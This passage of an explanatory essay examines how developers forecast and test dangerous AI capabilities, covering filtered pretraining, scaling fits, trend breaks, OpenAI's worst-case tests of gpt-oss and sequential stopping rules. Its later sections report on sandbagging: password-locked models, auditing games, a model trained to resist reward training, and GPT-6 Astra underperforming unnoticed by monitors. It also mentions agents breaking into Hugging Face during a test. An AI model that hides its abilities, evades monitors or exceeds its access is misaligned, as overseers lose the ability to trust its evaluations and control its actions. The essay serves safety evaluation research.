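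Researchers can still score forecasters on questions whose answers become known, such as the results of laboratory trials, and give more weight to those who do well. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who had predicted the results of the Active Site trial most accurately. Their median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe in 2028 was 0.18%, not far below the 0.3% for all respondents. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so even these forecasters disagreed by a factor of more than 70.

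## Smaller models and trend lines

Researchers have no catastrophe to check a proxy against, but they can run controlled experiments on models too weak to cause one. They can also fit a curve to results from a series of weak models and extrapolate it to a stronger, untested model. Both methods assume that results from small models predict results from large ones.

### Training a model without hazardous biology

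O'Brien and colleagues wrote their corrected versions of WMDP for an experiment of this kind. They wanted to know whether a model trained without text on hazardous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone later tried to train it in. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text without the hazardous biology, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. This comparison would be very expensive with a frontier model, because the developer would have to pay for full training more than once.

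The filter began with a list of keywords from the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. The stricter version removed every document containing two or more of these keywords, about 8% of the main training text. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering increased total compute by less than 1%.

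On the fill-in version of WMDP-Bio, the filtered models scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology. But the unfiltered model scored only 36% on the fill-in questions, against 25% for guessing, so filtering could lower the score by only 11 points before it reached chance. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a weak model's score at chance, but it can't show how far filtering would lower the score of a model that would otherwise score near the top.

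The filtered models' resistance to later training is more impressive. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the WMDP papers themselves, the models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best protections added after training had withstood. Further training on unrelated data left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly weakened those other protections.

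The 300 million tokens are a small amount, about 0.05% of the text each model had already been trained on, and the extra training took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, and suggest that an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good hazardous text. That seems plausible, but they tested only proxy text, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how well training on real hazardous text would work.

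O'Brien and colleagues tried without success to improve on the filter by having another model rewrite the papers with false information and mixing the results into training. They expected this to make relearning harder, but the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions often rose. False papers shouldn't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models had learned something dangerous.

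The experiment also produced a hazardous collection of documents, because its filter picked out the text most relevant to misuse from a huge dataset. O'Brien and colleagues withheld this collection but released their models, which are weaker than others already available.

### What may not carry over to a frontier model

The filtered models could still answer questions when given the relevant abstract, so a frontier model with a search tool could probably look up much of what a filter had removed. Some protections added after training stopped models from using supplied text, but no combination of protections withstood both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a model that can read a hundred papers and work out which parts matter, because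 a novice can't do that.

The experiment also did not test whether a model could use long reasoning to reconstruct a missing fact from the general biology it retained. A stronger model might be able to do this, but the models in the experiment answered one question at a time and had no training in following instructions.

Size itself may matter too. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations for each of these models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, quotes Sam McCandlish of Anthropic as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. A model near that limit would have used over 4,000 times as much compute as the filtered ones. It would also have been trained on far more text, so a filter that misses the same fraction of hazardous documents would let many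 more through.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses a related problem with training improvements, many of which help little in small models and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Filtering could also become more or less effective with size. The obvious remedy, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend, is to repeat the experiment at several sizes and look for a trend.

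### How a scaling fit works

The most regular trend in language models concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, and loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute on it. Test scores are less regular. They tend to stay near chance, rise, and then level off near the top. A common way to describe this is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of compute:

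score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀C))

Here C is the training compute, g is the score from guessing, b sets how steeply the curve rises and a sets where it rises. Researchers choose the a and b that best fit the scores of the models they have, then use the curve to predict the score at a larger C.

Suppose an evaluator has three weak models and a four-choice test, so g = 0.25. The table shows two curves, one with a = −28.8 and b = 1.1, and the other with a = −56.4 and b = 2.3.

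| Training compute (operations) | Gentle curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (tested) | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| 10²² (tested) | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| 10²³ (tested) | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 10²⁴ (predicted) | 31.2% | 42.4% |
| 10²⁵ (predicted) | 41.1% | 81.3% |

The curves never differ by more than half a percentage point on the tested models. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.4 points, so the evaluator can't tell which curve is right. Yet at 10²⁵ operations, one curve predicts a score far below the 61% that people scored on WMDP's biology questions, and the other predicts one far above it.

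Adding more models of the same size would improve the prediction only slowly, because they all fall on the flat part of the curve. A single model at 10²⁴ would resolve the uncertainty, but the evaluator would then be measuring the stronger model's performance instead of predicting it.

### Two early methods of prediction

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information out of the flat part. If researchers train a weak model on examples of a task, it rises above chance at an earlier stage than it otherwise would, and more examples bring the rise forward further. Snell and colleagues describe the rise with a bent line:

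score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, B is the score before that point and A is the slope after it. The paper measures how E changes with the number of training examples, then extrapolates down to the few that fit in a prompt.

They tested this on four standard tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge, for which stronger models had already shown when the rise happens. Their predictions of E were within 0.1 units of loss. In some cases, the predictions required only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the rise.

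A factor of four gives little warning, since it covers just over half of one row in the table above. Using the method on a dangerous ability would also require writing good answers to the dangerous task and training a model on them, which is much of what a proxy task is meant to avoid. Using the method on the proxy is safer but predicts only the proxy score.

Another approach draws on many developers' models at once. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 models from 21 families on common tests. One underlying factor, which they call general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Simplified to that one factor, their model has two parts:

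general capability = θ × log C + ν

log odds of success on a harder task = β × general capability + α

θ and ν vary by model family because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but β and α are the same for all families. Researchers can therefore predict a model's performance on a harder task from its ordinary test scores, even when its compute is secret.

Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of AI agents using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is a good result, though GPT-4 already existed and its scores were known. They also published their fitted curves so that others could check them against future models, which is a stricter test.

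### How well general ability predicts hazard scores

If one factor explains most test scores, it may also explain scores on hazardous knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Safetywashing*, a wider study of whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. The researchers combined 12 general tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on WMDP.

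| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count more hazardous knowledge as less safety. The absolute values are higher than the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of their general tests. So in 2024, someone who knew only the general ability of chat models could have ranked them on WMDP fairly well.

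Some of this agreement comes from what the tests share. The general tests include MMLU and a medical exam, which, like WMDP, are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest available for download, and a wide range raises correlations. Frontier models are much closer together in ability. If their general ability varied only a quarter as much, with the same scatter around the trend, a correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.41. A developer deciding between two strong models would learn little from a correlation that weak.

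Newer results are consistent with this. Epoch AI placed GPT-6.2 Astra roughly 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but SecureBio found no distinct jump in biology. The Grok models' scores on WMDP and on virology troubleshooting have also moved in opposite directions.

The filtered models are the clearest exception because they match the unfiltered model in general ability but score much lower on hazardous biology. General ability therefore doesn't determine the hazard score. A trend fitted to ordinary models would overestimate a filtered model's hazardous knowledge and underestimate that of a model specially trained in a hazardous field.

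### Forecasts that 2025 and 2026 put to the test

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known trends in AI. It is the time a human needs for software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that it doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an updated estimate, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold.

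Later models provide a test of both rates. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the slower rate predicted about 7 hours by November 2026 and the faster one about 52. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The slower rate's prediction was too low by a factor of almost four, and the faster rate's was too high by a factor of about two.

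The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so part of the earlier speed-up may have come from how easy this range was to get through.

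The top score on the ECI also rose faster than its trend predicted. It had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra by 5 points. A 5-point gain would have taken more than four months at the earlier rate, but this one took about two. One model is weak evidence of a lasting change, but anyone who had used the earlier trend to forecast when a model this strong would appear would have predicted too late a date.

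That line also obscures differences between companies. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, when it began large-scale training of reasoning models. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, and it then took the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, and the industry's line bends when a different company takes the lead. A developer forecasting its next model should probably fit a trend to its own models alone, though it would then have few data points.

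Epoch AI examined four measures of progress and found no acceleration on one, an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on this kind of work. Progress could easily be uneven across hazardous tasks in the same way. Hacking resembles the coding that companies train for, and AISI's estimates show progress there speeding up, but progress on laboratory advice may be slower.

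### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, which had been the most regular measure, showed a much larger break. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and proposed that developers use pretraining loss in shared safety standards. METR analysed the 13 released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

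If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 2% more probability, and a fall of 0.156 means about 17% more. Extending the old line from February to November would have given a predicted fall of less than 0.02, while METR's new line gives about 0.12.

The exact multiple is uncertain. METR's estimates range from about 4 to 10 depending on how it fits the trend, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the set of test code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and Anthropic's loss also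 seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the new trend line is as poor a guide as the old one, because it reflects a one-time backlog of research.

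### Why falling loss is a poor guide to danger

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in loss. The tests behind both indices allow long answers, and in a research note that Techkoll describes, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use them. A model can get better at using long answers while its loss barely changes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). At 14 points a year, that gap equals about 19 months of progress. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model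 will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues had good reason to use loss to measure scale, because models with the same loss tended to perform similarly. That assumption is no longer safe for reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress isn't reflected in loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies. If it does, the kind of limit on loss that Pachocki proposes would at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

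Loss may still predict reasonably well what a model can recall, which WMDP measures. It is a worse predictor of skill at hacking or long laboratory projects, which depend more on practice and long reasoning. Nobody has published a curve linking loss to either skill. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

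Compute has a similar weakness as a measure. If most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as McCandlish says, much of their improvement came from better methods. Better methods change θ and ν in Ruan and colleagues' equation, and a fit to older models can't predict those changes.

These failures matter most for deciding when to test. Suppose a developer expects trouble once its models gain another 10 points on the ECI. At 14 points a year, it has almost nine months. If the rate doubles, it has just over four, and a developer that runs its full tests every six months would find out too late. Released models also lag behind companies' internal ones. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's data include an internal model from November that scored well above Fable 5.2, so a trend based on public models can already be out of date when it is drawn. Developers can use a trend to decide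 to test earlier, but it is too unreliable to justify skipping a test.

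## What testing a model at full strength adds

A developer that tests a strong model directly, instead of extrapolating from weaker ones, still has to choose which version to test. The ordinary version may refuse dangerous questions, and an attacker might be able to train it to do more. OpenAI had to consider both problems before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built and tested full-strength variants. It is the fullest public comparison of a model's ordinary and worst-case abilities.

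### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with models already available, and how far somebody could raise its scores after release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, data from the hazardous field and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model further with OpenAI's own methods. They produced one variant for biology and another for hacking, and released neither.

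They compared the biology variant with experts, a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse, and three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The table combines their results with the expert baselines from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Full-strength gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
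|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-response questions on developing a biological weapon | about 20% | Above | Lower | No clear difference |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge test | 80% | Below | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | Below | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Lower | Clearly higher |

SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the variant scored about as well as o3 on average and 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access.

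OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level, so a gpt-oss variant that mostly scored lower than o3 should be below High too. But o3 was itself a close case. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods before the release, points out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so the conclusion depended heavily on whether extra training could get gpt-oss past the experts on that test, which it couldn't.

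The gpt-oss variant's failure to reach the ProtocolQA threshold looks less reassuring now than it did in 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI places at High, also falls short of that threshold, so missing it is poor evidence that a model is below High. TroubleshootingBench better supports OpenAI's verdict that the variant is below High, because GPT-6 Astra beat the expert threshold on that test and the variant didn't.

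The comparison with other open models probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, because Wallace and colleagues gave the others neither the extra training nor the same tools. Overstating the lead is the safer mistake for a company deciding whether its own release adds risk, but the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the existing models already were. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of small improvements could bring open models to a dangerous level. Ten releases that each beat the previous best by 3 points would raise the best score by 30, even if every developer correctly described its own contribution as small.

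### Refusal and ability

A full-strength variant can outscore the ordinary model because it answers questions that the ordinary model refused, or because it has become more able. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, combines the two in a simple measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Compliance is how often a model goes along with dangerous requests. In Meta's Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the product of compliance and dangerous knowledge grew with model size. A larger model knows more, so it withholds more when it refuses.

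The same idea can divide a full-strength result into its two parts. Suppose the ordinary model answers a share c of the questions and would get a share a₀ right if it answered them all. The full-strength variant answers them all and gets a₁ right. The total gain is then

a₁ − a₀c = a₀(1 − c) + (a₁ − a₀)

where the first term on the right comes from ending refusals and the second from greater ability. If c is 10%, a₀ is 50% and a₁ is 60%, the score rises from 5% to 60%. Of those 55 points, 45 come from ending refusals and only 10 from training that made the model more able.

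To measure a₀, an evaluator needs an intermediate variant that doesn't refuse but has no extra training in the field. Wallace and colleagues made one and reported its results alongside the others. METR had urged OpenAI to say which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability.

On the free-response test, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused every question, while the full-strength variant beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to ending refusals and to web browsing, so the released model evidently had much of the knowledge already.

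OpenAI checked that the model never refused the protocol debugging questions, so its low scores there reflect a lack of ability. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI had added practice material closer to ProtocolQA, and the variant still didn't reach the expert baseline. Practice on similar material should inflate the score if it has any effect, so falling short after practice is stronger evidence of inability than falling short without it.

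Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which several copies of the model answer a question independently and the most common answer is used. This did not improve results on the tacit-knowledge test. Voting makes a model more consistent, which helps on questions it usually gets right and hurts on questions it usually gets wrong. If a model picks the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote among 15 copies is right about 79% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, it is right about 21% of the time. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would show no gain.

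### Little change in hacking

Extra training helped much less with hacking. The variant scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did better than both. No model completed any of the five practice networks unaided.

The ordinary gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much either. The trained variant made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as managing time and sticking with a promising approach, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training in those skills.

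Three other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points each. Wallace and colleagues then estimated what persistence alone could achieve, using a curve for the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt. An α below 1 means attempts tend to fail in the same ways, so each new one adds less than an independent attempt would. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could probably make that many attempts, but one attacking a live network would risk detection long before the last.

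### A better estimate of ability, with the same link to harm

Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as "benign proxy evaluations" that measure important bottleneck steps. Full-strength training therefore improved their estimate of what gpt-oss could do on those proxies, but gave no new evidence about how well the proxies predict real harm.

The earlier example with invented pass rates illustrates how much this can limit the benefit. When 10% of models were hazardous, better elicitation reduced the chance that a failing model was hazardous from 5.6% to 0.9%, but this assumed that almost every hazardous model has the skill the proxy tests. If a fifth of hazardous models lacked that skill and would help an attacker in some other way, only 80% of hazardous models would pass even with perfect elicitation. A model that failed would then have a 3.6% chance of being hazardous, which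 only a better proxy could reduce.

The conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited. This may well be right, since similar models were already available, but the experiments measured test scores rather than harm.

Outsiders also can't tell how close the variant came to OpenAI's High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to reach a threshold. According to OpenAI, every model it tested on the tacit-knowledge questions beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none beat the experts' most common answers, which scored 80%.

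The training included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. This was a sensible way to make the variant as capable as possible, but a high WMDP score would now partly reflect memory of the questions. An evaluator who wanted to test the variant with WMDP would have to use the withheld biology questions or write new ones. Evaluators who plan a full-strength test should therefore decide beforehand which tests to keep out of the training.

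### When elicitation gives an upper bound

A full-strength test is meant to find a level of ability that the model won't exceed in an attacker's hands. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two requirements for such a limit. The evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they stand in for. The model must also perform as well in the test as it would in real use, even if it has some tendency to hold back.

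A company can meet the first requirement against a lone attacker fairly easily, by using more skilled people and more computing power. This is much harder when the weights are public, because the attackers include anyone who downloads the model, using whatever methods appear later. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could match the whole machine-learning research community. A developer that keeps the weights private can repeat the test as methods improve, but OpenAI had only one chance to test gpt-oss before releasing it.

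Even the bound for 2025 applied only to the assumed attacker. METR notes that the review excluded better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that did major retraining and then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues list further reasons why they may have underestimated the maximum, including small training sets and simple tools. They may also have underestimated it because OpenAI's filter had halved the amount of some biology-related text in gpt-oss's original training, and an attacker could put such text back. gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict, which suggests that restoring the text would bring no quick gain, but nobody tried it. Although the study was meant to find the model's maximum ability, OpenAI's model card describes the capture-the-flag scores as probable lower bounds.

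For the second requirement, one of the two methods Redwood Research compares is prompting a model that doesn't refuse. This is convenient because evaluators can use the same model for many tests. It works if the model holds back on tasks in general, since training it to be helpful on a wide range of tasks should remove that tendency. It can fail if the model holds back only on a few important tasks that the training didn't include.

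Evaluators can instead train the model on the task they want to measure. This should stop the model from holding back, even if it does so only on some tasks, provided that the training includes those tasks and reliably rewards better performance. Training the model to imitate human examples may not be enough if it can do better than the people who wrote them, or if it works best in ways that people wouldn't think of. Training by reward can fail if the model never tries its best approach, because the evaluator then can't reward that approach.

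Choosing the training tasks is also difficult, because training on the exact dangerous task may teach the model an ability it didn't have, while training only on different tasks may leave selective underperformance in place. Redwood Research's author didn't think models of the time could underperform so selectively, in which case prompting would have been enough. This is less reassuring now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to do so, could underperform on tests without its monitors noticing.

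### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden ability

Evaluators normally can't check whether elicitation has found all of a model's abilities, because they don't know what those abilities are. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues addressed this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't, then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The tasks were harmless and had known answers: writing code, explaining errors in code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

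A little training often recovered most of the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on a weaker model's answers left some of the ability hidden, even when more of those answers were added. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's test of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude.

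When the researchers had no good examples and could only grade the model's own attempts, the outcome depended on how poorly the locked model performed. Reward-based training recovered much of the coding ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. One method sampled 640 attempts per round. If 1 in 1,000 attempts were correct on average, a round would have a 53% chance (0.999⁶⁴⁰) of producing none.

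These locks may be easier to open than one that arises naturally. In a small artificial task, models that learned to hide the ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it afterwards. The method also tests only whether training can recover an ability that some prompt would reveal. It can't show what an attacker could add with new tools or large amounts of further training.

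*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a harder version of the method, in which the model's internal representations also differ when the password is missing.

### Later tests

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately underperformed to hide some of their ability. A blue team had to find those two. It judged only one of the five models correctly without training them, and two correctly when it could train them.

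Training on one correct example from the test recovered the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, which then did at least as well as they did with the password. But some honest models improved too, by 10 points in one case, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The gain could also overstate how much a model had hidden. One sandbagging model gained about 35 points on a hacking test where it had hidden only 13. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate when the goal is an upper bound on a model's ability.

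Two other results from the game are more worrying. Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but it recovered no hidden ability and generally lowered their scores. A model that answers everything may therefore still be well short of full strength. Training on other tasks recovered ability in the model that underperformed on many tests, but not in the one that underperformed only on the hacking test.

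Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) simulated OpenAI's biology set-up with a much smaller model in *Exploration Hacking*. They first trained the model to do badly on WMDP questions labelled as an evaluation. They then rewarded it for correct answers, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The model improved on unlabelled questions but got worse on the labelled ones. Brief training on correct worked examples raised its accuracy on the labelled questions from 80% to 98%, which matched an ordinary model given the reward training. The recovery carried over to VCT.

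A model that resists reward-based training can therefore appear to have no hidden capabilities. There is no evidence that gpt-oss resisted training in this way. Jang and colleagues had to train the behaviour into their model, and they found that several monitoring methods could detect it. Still, their result is a good reason to train with worked examples as well as rewards, as Wallace and colleagues did for hacking. This is harder to do safely in biology, because examples close to the target task would be hazardous.

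### Whether to create a full-strength variant

The argument for testing a model at full strength is simplest when a developer plans to publish the weights, because attackers will then be able to train the model themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, calls this worst-case testing necessary before an open release, since ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what the model could do. It adds that one skilled team can modify a model and share the result with many people who couldn't have done the work themselves.

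*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that, under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, companies should match the elicitation that potential misusers could manage, for example by training the model further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that includes training a model on the ability under test, but criticises it for not specifying what resources attackers are assumed to have.

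The argument against testing at full strength is that it creates the kind of dangerous model the test is meant to warn about. A full-strength variant would be dangerous even if it always obeyed because, as CSIS points out, a model can do harm by following a malicious user's instructions. Anyone who stole it would have a finished model without needing the money, data or expertise to make one. A variant without refusals is also riskier to run. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with the usual safeguards off.

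Training a model further in a hazardous field to test it is much easier to justify before an open release than for a closed model. The danger a stolen variant would add depends on what attackers could already get. Once the ordinary gpt-oss weights were public, anyone with a few million dollars and the right skills could try to make a variant similar to OpenAI's, so OpenAI's private copy added fairly little danger. A closed model's weights are secret, and outsiders can usually only try to trick the model into answering. A version that doesn't refuse is enough to estimate what they could achieve. Further training mainly shows what would happen if someone stole the weights, and it creates a second, more dangerous set of weights to steal.

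Developers of open models can also release them in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives evaluators more time to find a problem while the company can still hold the model back.

### Eliciting on harmless tasks only

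As a middle course, evaluators can train a model to do its best on harmless tasks while leaving its refusals of dangerous ones in place. They can write correct examples for this training openly, and the work produces no instructions for causing harm.

The evidence is mixed on whether this is enough. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the subjects had different passwords. Training on subjects they hadn't locked was much less effective. With Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models, training on other tasks helped only with the one that underperformed broadly. Training on unrelated harmless tasks should therefore remove a general habit of underperforming, but it could easily miss an ability that the model hides only in biology.

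Training on examples from the proxy test is probably the safest effective method. Correct answers to harmless laboratory problems are harmless too, and Taylor and colleagues recovered hidden ability with only one example from the test they were using. The evaluator has to keep the training questions separate from those used for scoring. The method also recovers ability only on the proxy and doesn't show how the model would behave on the target task.

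For gpt-oss, this approach would probably have led OpenAI to the same decision, because the variant fell short of experts on protocol tests, and the ordinary model didn't refuse those questions. But OpenAI would have missed how much knowledge of biological weapons the model had, which only a version that answered could reveal. The gaps may be larger for newer models. GPT-6 Astra refused 16 of the 60 questions on the Gryphon tacit-knowledge test, so harmless elicitation alone would leave more than a quarter of that test unmeasured.

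Harmless training data also doesn't guarantee a harmless model. Wallace and colleagues warn that training for ordinary science can raise dangerous abilities as a by-product, and Tse and colleagues note that training on common, benign data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Evaluators should therefore protect or delete the resulting weights, as they would the weights of a full-strength variant. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that avoids creating new weights by changing the model's internal activations while it runs. The paper reports that this recovers as much hidden ability as further training does, but it tested models that researchers had made to underperform. Evaluators would still need evidence that the method works on a model that hides an ability without being made to.

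## Stopping a test once a threshold is reached

Evaluators can avoid making a full-strength variant if a weaker version of the model already meets the capability threshold. They start with the least dangerous test, raise the effort in steps and check the result before each new step. In biology, they might test the ordinary model, then that model with tools, then a version that doesn't refuse, and finally a version with further training in the hazardous field. If the ordinary model with tools meets the threshold, they don't need to make the last two versions.

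Evaluators can stop a test once a model reaches the threshold because an attacker who puts in more effort than they did should do at least as well. More training can lower a model's scores, as Taylor and colleagues found when they trained models to stop refusing, but an attacker could go back to the better version.

Evaluators can also stop early within a step. Each trial on a sensitive task may produce another hazardous answer or working attack that someone has to keep secure, so a shorter test creates less of this material.

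### Wald's test, trial by trial

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. It gives evaluators a rule for when to stop. Suppose they decide that a model with a 20% success rate on a proxy task is below the threshold and a model with a 50% success rate is above it. They accept a 5% chance of error each way. After every trial, they update a running total:

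success: add ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.916

failure: add ln(0.50/0.80) = −0.470

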